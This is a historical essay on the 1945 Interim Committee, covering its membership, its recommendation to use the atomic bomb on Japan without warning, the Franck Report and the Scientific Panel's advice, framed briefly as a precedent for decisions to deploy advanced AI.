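# The Interim Committee of 1945 as a precedent for decisions to deploy advanced AI

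## The bomb project in spring 1945 and the creation of the Committee

The Interim Committee was a secret body of eight men that Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up in May 1945 to advise on atomic energy. It began work in the last months of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme under General Leslie Groves that built the first atomic bombs. People mostly remember the Committee for recommending, on 1 June 1945, that the bomb be used on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, but its official task was to advise on secrecy, publicity and the control of atomic energy after the war. The episode is worth comparing with decisions to deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because a handful of insiders advised on whether and how to use a dangerous new technology.

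### The war and the bomb

Germany surrendered in the same week that the Committee first met, which left the Allies fighting only Japan. Louis Morton wrote in his study for the U.S. Army that by 1 June the war against Japan was going very well. American forces had taken Manila and Iwo Jima and were winning on Okinawa, and submarines and aircraft had almost completely cut Japan off from the raw materials of the Indies. The Japanese government still showed no sign of surrendering unconditionally, the Allies' declared aim. Military planners therefore assumed that they would have to invade, first the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November 1945 and then the main island, Honshu, five months later. Admirals William Leahy and Ernest King thought that sea and air power could defeat Japan without an invasion. General Douglas MacArthur argued in April that bombing alone was an unproven way to win.

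On the night of 9 March 1945, American firebombs levelled nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed 90,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House*. The men who took up the question of the atomic bomb that May were therefore used to the idea of destroying large parts of a city, but not with one bomb from one aircraft.

The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany, but Germany was defeated before the bomb was ready. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, worked on two types. The gun type fired one piece of nuclear material into another, and the implosion type used conventional explosives to squeeze a ball of it. In July 1944, according to *Manhattan* (Jones 1985), project leaders learned that plutonium from the big production reactors would go off too early in a gun-type bomb. A plutonium bomb would have to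 use implosion, which nobody had yet shown to be feasible. The next month Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, a revised schedule. If implosion worked, there would be several bombs by June 1945. If it failed, the first bomb, a uranium gun type, would not be ready until 1 August, with one or two more by the end of the year. Work on implosion went slowly, and 1 August became the working date.

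### The briefing of 25 April

President Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Harry Truman took office knowing almost nothing about the bomb project. Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April. The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes, and the two men brought very different papers.

Stimson's three-page memorandum treated the bomb as a problem for the whole of civilisation. He called it "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", told Truman to expect it within four months, and warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely. If the weapon spread without control, he wrote, "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". He believed the United States had a moral responsibility for the consequences of developing the bomb. He also thought a working system of control might secure the peace.

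Groves's 23 pages were closer to a progress report. He covered the history of the project, the plants, the supply of ore, security, money, what other countries were doing, and the plan for using the bomb. On that plan he wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan" (quoted in Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Jones cites two earlier historians who also thought the planning had been directed at Japan from early on, although many of the project's scientists had joined to beat Hitler to the weapon.

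Truman may not have taken in much of this. Groves remembered, more than ten years later, that the President kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Stimson replied that they could not make it any shorter. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much new and surprising material in the time available.

The bigger gap was the lack of discussion about using the bomb, which a longer meeting would not have fixed. Stimson wrote about the world after the bomb, and Groves wrote as though its use were settled. The U.S. Army study describes a conversation mostly about political and diplomatic consequences, with little on when, how or whether to use the weapon. Truman approved only Stimson's proposal for a committee.

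### What Stimson asked the Committee to do

The push for a committee came from inside the project. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime research, had written to Stimson in September 1944 about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race. They wanted countries to exchange information and allow inspections. By the spring there were practical reasons too. Once a bomb exploded, the government would have to explain it to the public within hours, and after the war somebody would have to take over the plants. Only Congress could create a permanent agency for that, and almost none of its members knew about the project. Stimson's group would serve until a permanent body replaced it, which is why he called it "interim", according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014).

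Under the written mandate, members were to report on "temporary war controls and later publicity", meaning wartime restrictions and what the government would tell people afterwards. They were also to recommend arrangements for postwar research, development and control, and the necessary legislation. The mandate did not mention whether, when or where to drop a bomb.

Stimson covered the same subjects when he opened the first meeting on 9 May. Jones found that Stimson did not mention advice on military use, but thought it "almost inevitable" that the Committee would get into the subject, because wartime use and postwar control were so closely connected. R. Gordon Arneson, the Army lieutenant who kept the minutes, told Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Stimson never asked the members for their opinion on use and regarded that question as one for himself and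 Marshall to take to the President. But Arneson was speaking 44 years later, and the notes of 31 May and 1 June show the members discussing targets and agreeing on a recommendation.

Morton took nearly the opposite view in the U.S. Army study, writing that Truman approved the Committee so that it could consider these questions of when, how and whether to use the bomb. He relied on Stimson's 1947 magazine article and the later recollections of Truman and Byrnes. All three men were explaining the bombing after the event, so the mandate, written before there was a bombing to defend, is better evidence. Most likely, nobody formally assigned the question of use to the Committee, and the members took it up anyway with Stimson in the chair.

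Groves later gave a less flattering account of the Committee, saying its point was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decision alone. Wellerstein advises heavy scepticism about Groves's later recollections, which tend to be self-justifying. Groves's account is still hard to dismiss, because a committee of eminent civilians would give the War Department political cover whether or not Stimson wanted it for that purpose.

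Operational planning was already under way. The Target Committee, a separate group of officers and scientists under Groves, first met on 27 April, twelve days before the Interim Committee, and began drawing up a list of Japanese cities.

### Who sat on it, and who did not

| Member | Post in May 1945 | Whom or what he represented |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Stimson, chairman | Secretary of War | The department that ran the Manhattan Project |
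| George Harrison, alternate chairman | President of the New York Life Insurance Company | Stimson, as his special consultant |
| James Byrnes | None; a former senator and head of war mobilisation | Truman personally |
| Ralph Bard | Under Secretary of the Navy | The Navy |
| William Clayton | Assistant Secretary of State for economic affairs | The State Department |
| Vannevar Bush | Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development | Government war research |
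| James Conant | Chairman of the National Defense Research Committee; president of Harvard | Government war research |
| Karl Compton | Chief of the Office of Field Service under Bush; president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Government war research |

Groves was never a member of the Committee but, like Marshall, attended meetings by invitation. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was one of its scientific advisers. Some teaching pages misstate who led the Committee. The introduction on Teaching American History, for example, names Groves and Oppenheimer as its chairs.

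The War Department had two of the eight seats, including the chair. The three scientists were administrators who had spent the war organising weapons research, and Conant had helped Groves choose between bomb designs. The letter of September 1944 shows that this did not make them complacent, but every member with technical knowledge had helped run the bomb project. Secrecy made it difficult to find a scientist from outside the project who knew enough to be useful.

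No member of Congress sat on the Committee either, though Byrnes, a former senator, knew the Senate well. As Arneson told Johnson, Stimson had been asking Congress for money without being able to explain why, and had briefed only three or four of its leaders, who promised complete secrecy.

Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States could not use the bomb against a third country without British consent, so Britain had a veto but no seat on the Interim Committee. Britain gave its consent through another body, the Combined Policy Committee (1945), where Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson announced on 4 July that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. This was a month after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation. Stimson also chaired the 4 July meeting, which Bush attended as a member and Harrison as a guest.

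None of the eight held a post concerned with Japan either. The only man from the State Department dealt with economic affairs. This omission matters more than the others for the advice on use, because the case for the bomb depended on how leaders in Tokyo would react to it, and no member was responsible for knowing that. The Committee did hear from industry executives on 1 June. Their companies, which included DuPont and Westinghouse, had built and run the project's plants. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Committee came away more convinced that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in production facilities.

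Byrnes was probably the most influential member, although he held no office. He and Truman had been colleagues in the Senate, he had been at the Yalta conference with Roosevelt in February, and Truman made him Secretary of State on 3 July. Morton credits him with being the first to tell Truman about the bomb, although Arneson thought it was Stimson. Byrnes could go and see the President directly, while the other members had to go through Stimson or a department head. The Nuclear Museum describes him as a believer in "atomic diplomacy", the use of the bomb as leverage in dealings with other powers. The evidence for his dominance is partly circumstantial, but he did propose the wording of the recommendation on 1 June.

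At its second meeting, on 14 May, the Committee added a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, where Fermi had worked since 1944 after coming from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab). Lawrence ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Compton headed the Met Lab and was the brother of Karl Compton, a member of the Committee. Scientists in Chicago had been raising doubts since early in the year, and the Nuclear Museum suggests that the Panel was partly a way to appease scientists who were uneasy about military use. Its examples of that unease, a report by Met Lab scientists and a petition, both came after 14 May, so they cannot have been the reason for creating the Panel.

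### Press statements and a bill

Notes survive from eight Committee meetings between 9 May and 19 July, all of them in the Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*. The recommendation on using the bomb came out of three of these meetings. Much of the Committee's remaining work was on the tasks named in its mandate, beginning with what to tell the public.

The Committee oversaw two statements, one for Truman to issue and a longer one from Stimson on the history of the project. Arthur Page, an old associate of Stimson's who worked in public relations, wrote Truman's. Arneson wrote Stimson's, and told Johnson that nobody gave him any guidance. He tried to rank the contributions of various scientists but could not, and was glad when the British asked for the passage to be removed. After the test on 16 July produced a higher yield than expected, the drafters strengthened Truman's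 statement.

At the end of July Arneson flew the final version of the statement to the Potsdam conference in Germany, where Truman was meeting the Soviet and British leaders. Stimson had sent a cable asking for permission to issue the statement, and Truman wrote his approval on the back: "Release when ready, but not sooner than August 2." Arneson and Johnson both concluded that Truman was answering Stimson's request, though Arneson conceded that the note could also be read as an order to drop the bomb. The White House issued the statement on 6 August, the day of Hiroshima.

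The postwar work went more slowly. Only four members, Bush, Conant, Karl Compton and Harrison, met on 19 July to discuss a draft law by two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury (Interim Committee, 1945). The draft provided for a commission of nine, four of them serving officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall answered that Congress would act faster if the commission reflected the subject's military nature. Harrison proposed a compromise in which a separate board would look after military interests and the President could hand the whole field to the armed forces in an emergency. Conant worried about the commission's sweeping powers over university research, and Compton suggested exempting experiments below a threshold of energy release. Bush thought the censorship clauses too broad, and the others generally agreed that too much secrecy could cause the country to lose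 its lead.

The members also considered two longer-term items that day. They postponed discussion of Bush and Conant's tentative paper on international control through the United Nations until after Potsdam, when the full Committee could meet, but Hiroshima was bombed before that discussion could take place. They also agreed to ask the Panel for a detailed programme of future research. In their reply of 17 August, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told Stimson that the nation's safety could not rest mainly on technical superiority and depended on making future wars impossible.

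Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the Committee's bill in Congress on 3 October 1945. They held a single day of hearings, which Arneson thought was the wrong way to pass a vital law. Scientists objected that the bill gave the military too much control, and it stalled. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. It put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, as Bush and Conant had advocated in July 1945, and left the armed services a liaison committee.

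## How the Committee recommended use without warning, and how much that counted

The Committee held its main discussion of how to use the bomb on the afternoon of 31 May 1945. By then the Target Committee had been choosing Japanese cities for a month, and Stimson had just spent two days arguing about them.

### The Target Committee's cities

The choice of cities followed from the design of the weapon. Los Alamos was building a bomb that would do most of its damage by blast, which is most destructive to light buildings packed close together. *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009) shows that this reasoning was well advanced before senior officials in Washington discussed targets. In December 1944 William Parsons, the head of the laboratory's ordnance division, already thought the only open question was which Japanese city to destroy first.

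At its first meeting, on 27 April, the Target Committee decided to look for "large urban areas of not less than 3 miles in diameter". It ranked Tokyo low because firebombs had already burned most of it. The Nuclear Museum, citing Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (p. 632), adds that the target had to be a city that blast could damage effectively and that was likely to escape attack until August. Rhodes reports (p. 627) that Groves wanted an untouched city so that he could measure the bomb's effects accurately.

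The group met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office and rejected an isolated military target because it worried that a bomb could miss a small target in open country and be wasted. According to Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings*, the members also wanted the crew to see the target, so they planned to have three alternative targets and wait for good weather over one of them. They liked Kyoto partly because they thought its "highly intelligent" inhabitants would understand what the weapon meant.

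On 28 May they settled on Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. The Energy Department's history at the Atomic Archive adds a fourth, the Kokura Arsenal. The first three had war industries, but their biggest factories stood on the outskirts. The members therefore agreed to ignore the industrial areas, leave the exact aiming point to the base in the Pacific, and try to put the first bomb in the centre of the city.

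Stimson and Marshall were thinking along different lines. On 16 May Stimson had told Truman that the rule of sparing civilians as far as possible should apply to new weapons too. On 29 May Marshall told Stimson that the bomb might first be used against a straight military objective such as a large naval installation. If that did not work, he said, the United States could name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave them. The next morning Stimson called Groves in and asked for the Target Committee's report. Groves said he would rather show it to Marshall first. By Groves's later account, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin". Stimson and Marshall refused to approve the three cities, Kyoto in particular.

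### The meeting of 31 May

The Committee met from 10.00 to 1.15 and again from 2.15 to 4.15, with Marshall, Groves and the Scientific Panel attending. Stimson began by asking them to see the project as "a new relationship of man to the universe" and not just as a weapon. They spent most of the morning discussing the postwar world, including whether to tell the Soviet Union about atomic energy and on what terms. Burr lists the day's other topics as the expected stages of bomb development, secrecy, cooperation with "like-minded" powers, the effect on Japan and the problem of "undesirable scientists".

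At lunch, some of those present discussed a demonstration, meaning an explosion over an uninhabited place to show the bomb's power. Marshall had proposed targeting a naval base and giving a warning two days earlier, but he left at that point for other business and missed the discussion of targets.

Arneson recorded little of what followed. He noted "much discussion concerning various types of targets and the effects to be produced". Stimson then concluded, with "general agreement", that the United States would give Japan no warning, and that it "could not concentrate on a civilian area" but should try to impress as many of the inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested that a "vital war plant" with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", would have this effect.

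Everyone that day was discussing how to use the bomb, and Malloy finds no evidence that any high-level American official ever considered whether to use it.

Stimson's two conditions conflicted, and Conant's formula let him keep both. The factory made the target military, while the houses provided light buildings for the blast to flatten and the people it was meant to impress. The historian Barton Bernstein calls the result an uneasy endorsement of "terror bombing", because civilians, including women and children, lived in the workers' houses. The formula also met the Target Committee's size criterion, since a big plant surrounded by housing would normally be in a large urban area. But it contradicted the 28 May decision to ignore the factories and aim for the middle of the city.

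Groves knew about that decision and did not correct Stimson or Conant. Malloy thinks Groves withheld it, and that Stimson was also deceiving himself about how military such a target was. The charge against Groves is a little weaker than the one against Stimson, because Stimson had sent for the Target Committee's report the day before and could have read the aiming instructions himself, unless they were missing from the papers Groves's staff fetched. In any case, the crews followed the Target Committee. While on the Pacific island of Tinian, they chose their own aiming points to do the most damage to the city as a whole.

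The members also had little information when they predicted the effect on Japan. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," Oppenheimer said later. The U.S. Army study found that the officers planning the invasion, for their part, never took the bomb into account, because it was so secret.

The government also had not decided what surrender terms it would accept. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador in Tokyo, urged Truman to promise that the Japanese could keep their emperor. Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines and sent him to Stimson and others. At a meeting on 29 May Stimson agreed in principle but wanted to wait. He complained in his diary that he could not mention the bomb, which governed the whole question, in front of some of the people there. When the Committee discussed a "psychological impression" two days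 later, there were still no agreed terms that a shaken Japanese government could accept. As Malloy points out, the Committee's conclusion concerned impressing the inhabitants of a city, and nobody seems to have asked how that would persuade the men in Tokyo who had to surrender.

### Byrnes's motion and the June meetings

The Atomic Archive lists the industrialists who came the next day as Walter Carpenter of DuPont, James White of Tennessee Eastman, George Bucher of Westinghouse and James Rafferty of Union Carbide. Their evidence on how far the Soviet Union lagged probably made it easier to put off talks with Moscow, though it had no direct bearing on Japan. A country with a lead of several years has time to use its weapon first and negotiate afterwards.

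Byrnes then moved that the Committee advise Stimson, its own chairman, that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without prior warning. The Committee agreed. It presented the recommendation modestly, as only its "present view", and called the final selection of the target "essentially a military decision".

Byrnes went straight from the meeting to Truman without waiting for Stimson to pass on the Committee's advice, and Truman reportedly agreed with it. Stimson spent part of the same day questioning General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, about a raid on Tokyo. Stimson believed the raid had broken a promise to him that the airmen would do only precision bombing in Japan.

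Stimson formally briefed Truman on 6 June. They agreed to tell the Soviet Union nothing about the bomb until a test had succeeded, and they wanted concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria in return for any atomic partnership. Stimson also gave two reasons for wanting to restrain the ordinary bombing of cities. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he was afraid that the Air Force would leave no city intact enough for the new weapon "to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. The second reason only makes sense if both men expected the bomb to be dropped on a city.

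On 21 June, after the Scientific Panel had reported on the alternatives, the Committee confirmed its advice to strike at the earliest opportunity and without warning. This time it described a "dual target", a military installation or war plant near "homes or other buildings most susceptible to damage". Three weeks earlier it had referred to workers' houses. Defining the buildings by how easily they would be damaged brought the Committee closer to the Target Committee's thinking.

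The Committee also made two recommendations about allies. The first was that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming conference. In the version at the Atomic Archive, he was only to mention that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. The second was that the United States revoke the clause in the Quebec Agreement that required British consent to the weapon's use. Burr sees this as a sign that the United States wanted sole control over nuclear use even before it first used the bomb. The clause was still in force on 4 July, when the British gave their consent.

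### From the recommendation to the two bombings

The Committee had little to do with what came next. According to its notes, the four members who met on 19 July heard Harrison read out the cables about the successful test on 16 July. They agreed that someone should send Oppenheimer a letter of congratulations, then moved on to the atomic energy bill.

Stimson alone did more to change the target list than the Committee did. Groves said in the 1960s that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed if Stimson had not vetoed it, and he still regarded the veto as "interference". Stimson raised the matter with Truman for the last time on 24 July, at Potsdam. In his diary, which Wellerstein quotes, Stimson made the strategic argument that destroying Kyoto would cause such bitterness that the Japanese might side with the Russians after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically.

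At the same meeting Stimson showed Truman a telegram listing when bombs would be ready. The first bomb of the tested type would be ready around 6 August and another around 24 August, followed by perhaps three in September and seven or more in December. The telegram left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first bomb listed. Wellerstein doubts that Truman realised two bombs would fall within days of each other.

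On 25 July General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, sent the strike order to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces. Stimson had personally approved it. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed visual bombing. Further bombs were to follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The officers probably discussed the text with Truman beforehand, but he did not sign it or any other order to use the bomb. Groves told an interviewer around 1963 that people imagined a formal paper from the President naming a place and a date, but "that is not the way it was done".

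American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The order already covered additional bombs, so nobody in Washington had to decide separately to use the second one.

On 10 August Groves told Marshall that the next bomb was ahead of schedule and that the Air Force could drop it within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo that this must not happen "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Nobody knows exactly when Marshall wrote his note, so the order of events that day is uncertain. But from 10 August the military needed the President's approval to drop another bomb, whereas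 before it could drop each one as soon as it was ready.

This was a pause, with no promise that it would last. According to a British embassy telegram of 14 August, published on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted as *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office* (2017), Truman was weighing a third atomic attack only hours before he learned of Japan's surrender.

The recommendation probably had its biggest effect on the most senior officials. It did not start the planning, pick the cities or fix the aiming points. On 29 May, Stimson, the Secretary of War, and the Army Chief of Staff were still discussing a naval target and warnings to civilians. After 1 June, the agreed advice was to bomb a city without warning, and both Stimson and the President's representative had endorsed it. Stimson returned to his doubts at Potsdam, where he asked Arnold about the killing of women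 and children, but by then the preparations were nearly complete.

### Stimson's account of 1947

The best-known description of the Committee comes from its chairman, Stimson. By 1946 church groups and journalists were criticising the bombings, and he answered them in *Harper's* magazine with *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947). He promised "an exact description of our thoughts and actions", based on the records and his own memory. He wrote that the Committee had "carefully considered" a detailed advance warning and a demonstration, but discarded both as impractical. Neither seemed likely to make Japan surrender, and both carried serious risks, since even a successful test in New Mexico would not prove that a bomb would explode when dropped from an aircraft.

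"Carefully considered" suggests a comparison of options, and the notes of 31 May, a long day spent mostly on other subjects, do not contain one. The idea of a demonstration came up informally over lunch, outside the minuted sessions, and part of what historians know about that conversation comes from a letter Lawrence wrote in August. The refusal to give a warning appears in the notes as part of a conclusion by Stimson, with no recorded argument for or against it. The Committee did return to its advice on 21 June with the Panel's report in hand, so it would be unfair to say that it never looked at the alternatives.

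Stimson's article makes two smaller changes that also improve the story. It says the Committee advised use without prior warning "[of the nature of the weapon]", but the bracketed words are not in the recommendations of 1 June or 21 June. They make the advice easier to reconcile with the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, in which the Allies called on Japan to surrender but did not mention an atomic bomb. The article also says that the aim was to shock Japan's "ruling oligarchy", whereas the discussion on 31 May was about the inhabitants. Malloy finds that the idea of shock became much more prominent and better defined after the war than it had been at the time.

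### Whether Truman made a decision

Truman always said that he had made the decision to use the bomb. In notes for a speech to journalists in December 1945, he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he had made it at Potsdam. Historians disagree about whether he really made a decision, and Burr sets out the main positions. Bernstein holds that Truman "never questioned" the assumption he inherited from Roosevelt's administration that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, says Truman made "a decision not to override previous plans". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made "a real decision" between different forms of diplomacy and warfare.

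There is plenty of evidence that American leaders were thinking about diplomacy. In mid-May Stimson compared America's position towards Moscow to a "royal straight flush" and expected the bomb to be the "master card". On 21 May Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until July, when the test would be over. Alperovitz reads this as atomic diplomacy, but Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, who agree on little else, both deny that Truman timed the conference to intimidate the Soviets. At Potsdam, Churchill thought the report of the test had made Truman "a changed man" who stood up to the Russians.

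None of this shows that Truman weighed using the bomb against not using it. Bernstein accepts that officials expected leverage from the weapon, but they could have had a diplomatic motive while also acting on an inherited assumption that it would be used. Truman did make a real choice about surrender terms when he and Byrnes refused to include a guarantee for the emperor in the Potsdam Declaration. On the bomb itself, Norris's description best fits the documents. It also fits the Committee's part, since Byrnes brought Truman a recommendation on how to carry out a plan already under way, and Truman let the plan go ahead.

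Wellerstein also doubts whether Truman understood what he was letting go ahead. On 25 July, the day of the strike order, Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to make "soldiers and sailors" the target "and not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". Bernstein and another historian, Richard Frank, think that Truman either did not grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself. Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman meant what he wrote. In his account, Truman understood Stimson's case for sparing Kyoto as a choice between a civilian target and a military one, and thought Hiroshima was the military one. On this reading, Truman reacted as he did on 10 August because he had just learned how many civilians were dead.

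The main difficulty for the view that Truman misunderstood the target is his conversation with Stimson on 6 June, when Stimson talked about needing an undamaged place to show what the bomb could do. But Truman was a new president in the middle of a war, and he may have forgotten this seven weeks later. If Byrnes and Stimson followed the Committee's wording and described the target as a war plant, he could have taken that for a military target, much as Stimson had. The case for a misunderstanding is plausible but rests heavily on one journal entry, which self-deception would explain about as well.

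## What the scientists advised and what happened to dissent

Truman may never have grasped what the bomb would do to a city. The scientists who knew most about it had no regular way of telling him, because Roosevelt had decided in 1941 to keep them out of policy. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that Vannevar Bush brought Roosevelt the MAUD report, a British study of how to build a uranium bomb, that year and explained that in Britain the scientists advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt preferred to leave nuclear policy to a high-level political committee. Bush then told the American scientists to help make the bomb and not to discuss or suggest policy. Citing Bush's diaries, Ord adds that Bush did this partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

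Ord thinks this was a big mistake, since politicians spent little time on nuclear policy and scientists did much of the best early thinking about it. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice and made clear that nobody had to follow it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr did get a hearing in 1944, when he proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. By Ord's account, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea immediately.

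When the Committee put Lawrence and Compton on its Scientific Panel in May 1945, it partly undid Bush's rule. The Panel was supposed to give expert advice and, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, to connect the project's scientists with policymakers. These jobs could conflict, because a Panel member who disagreed with his colleagues still had to decide how to present their case. Compton, as head of the Met Lab, was in this position more than anyone. The two best-known protests, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, show how well the Panel conveyed scientists' views to policymakers.

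### The demonstration idea

At lunch on 31 May, Lawrence suggested a demonstration of the bomb. The Atomic Archive lists four objections that came up: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might bring American prisoners of war into the area, they might shoot down the aircraft, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

The worries about prisoners and aircraft only make sense if the United States announced a time and place in Japanese territory. They don't apply to an explosion in an American desert or on an empty island with invited observers, or to one set off without notice over water near Tokyo.

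The fear of a dud was better founded, because nobody had yet tested either type of bomb. But a bomb dropped on a city could also fail, leaving the Japanese a large piece of enriched uranium to examine. Announcing a demonstration would mainly make a failure more embarrassing, because people would have come to watch. The risk of failure also decreased after the implosion design worked in New Mexico on 16 July. The four Committee members who met three days later did not reconsider a demonstration.

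Loss of shock value is the hardest objection to answer, because it applies to every kind of demonstration. The firebombing of Tokyo had not made Japan's leaders surrender, so an explosion over empty land might not have moved them. Any Japanese observers would also have had to convince generals who had not been there. On the other hand, the United States could still have bombed a city after a failed demonstration. It would have lost one bomb and perhaps a few weeks, and the invasion was not due until November. Whether that loss was acceptable depended on how many people were dying each week, and there is no sign that anyone at lunch tried to work it out.

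### The Franck Report

Compton briefed Met Lab scientists on the Committee's work on 2 June, and they decided to produce what the Department of Energy calls a "second opinion". Seven of them signed it on 11 June. James Franck, a Nobel Prize winner, chaired the group, and the other signatories were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch wrote the draft and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

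*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long. Scientists in Britain, France and the Soviet Union already knew the basic facts, and the Soviet Union could retrace the American work within a few years. A monopoly on uranium would not hold either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was bound to have some. Having more and better bombs than anyone else would not help, because an enemy afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were crowded into a few large cities. Without an international agreement, the only protection the group could think of was to scatter the people and industry of those cities across the country.

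The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. Other countries would not believe that a nation which had secretly built the bomb and used it without warning really wanted to abolish it. The report recommended first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

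The Franck Report also argued that if no international agreement was possible, an arms race was coming anyway and the United States should want it to start as late as possible. Other countries would move more slowly if they had to guess whether a bomb could work. Even a demonstration might therefore be a mistake, although without one the public might not pay for further research. The report thus opposed an early surprise attack whether or not international control was likely.

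The Franck Report also answered an argument that Szilard said he had heard from Byrnes that spring, that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The report pointed out that the United States had stockpiled poison gas without using it, and that the public had approved.

The Franck Report was fairly accurate in giving other countries three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years later. The report was less accurate about the weapon itself. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years' time, but the one dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. This error weakened its argument that the first bombs would be too weak to break Japan's resistance. The argument for delay also had a flaw that the scientists could not have known about. Soviet spies had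 been reporting on the project since early 1942 and by October 1945 had passed on a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, so the Soviet Union did not have to guess at American progress.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town. He left it with an assistant. Compton attached a covering note complaining that the authors had ignored "the probable net saving of many lives" (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). He also thought that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

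The complaint about lives was only partly fair. Franck's group had considered the point, writing that a loss of trust might outweigh "the saving of American lives", but they did not estimate how many lives were at stake or count Japanese ones. Burr notes that Compton still urged Stimson to study the report.

Nobody knows whether Stimson read the Franck Report. His assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him on 26 June, five days after the Committee had confirmed its advice. The report angered Manhattan Project officials so much that they altered every copy in ink, changing "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand times" and blotting out one sentence completely. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that he and his colleagues were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

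### The Panel's report of 16 June

The Panel gave its own answer in a two-page paper, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues 1945). After a preamble about improving international relations and saving American lives, the four physicists made three points.

They first recommended that, before using the weapon, the United States tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China that the bombs might be ready during the war and ask for suggestions on how to cooperate.

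In its second paragraph, the Panel wrote that scientists in the project disagreed about how to use the bomb, with opinions ranging from "a purely technical demonstration" to whatever military use would best bring about surrender. Supporters of a demonstration wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to save American lives and cared more about preventing war than about getting rid of one weapon. The Panel felt closer to this second group. The four physicists could not think of a demonstration that would probably make Japan surrender, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

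This summary was accurate but incomplete. Franck's group had wanted a demonstration mainly to make international control possible, and had allowed for a later attack on Japan. The Panel judged a demonstration only by whether it would end the war. It did not describe any of the demonstrations it had considered or discuss warning Japan, which could have been done without a demonstration.

In the last paragraph the physicists wrote that as scientists they had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy. They had thought about its political, social and military problems for longer than most citizens, but claimed no "special competence" in solving them.

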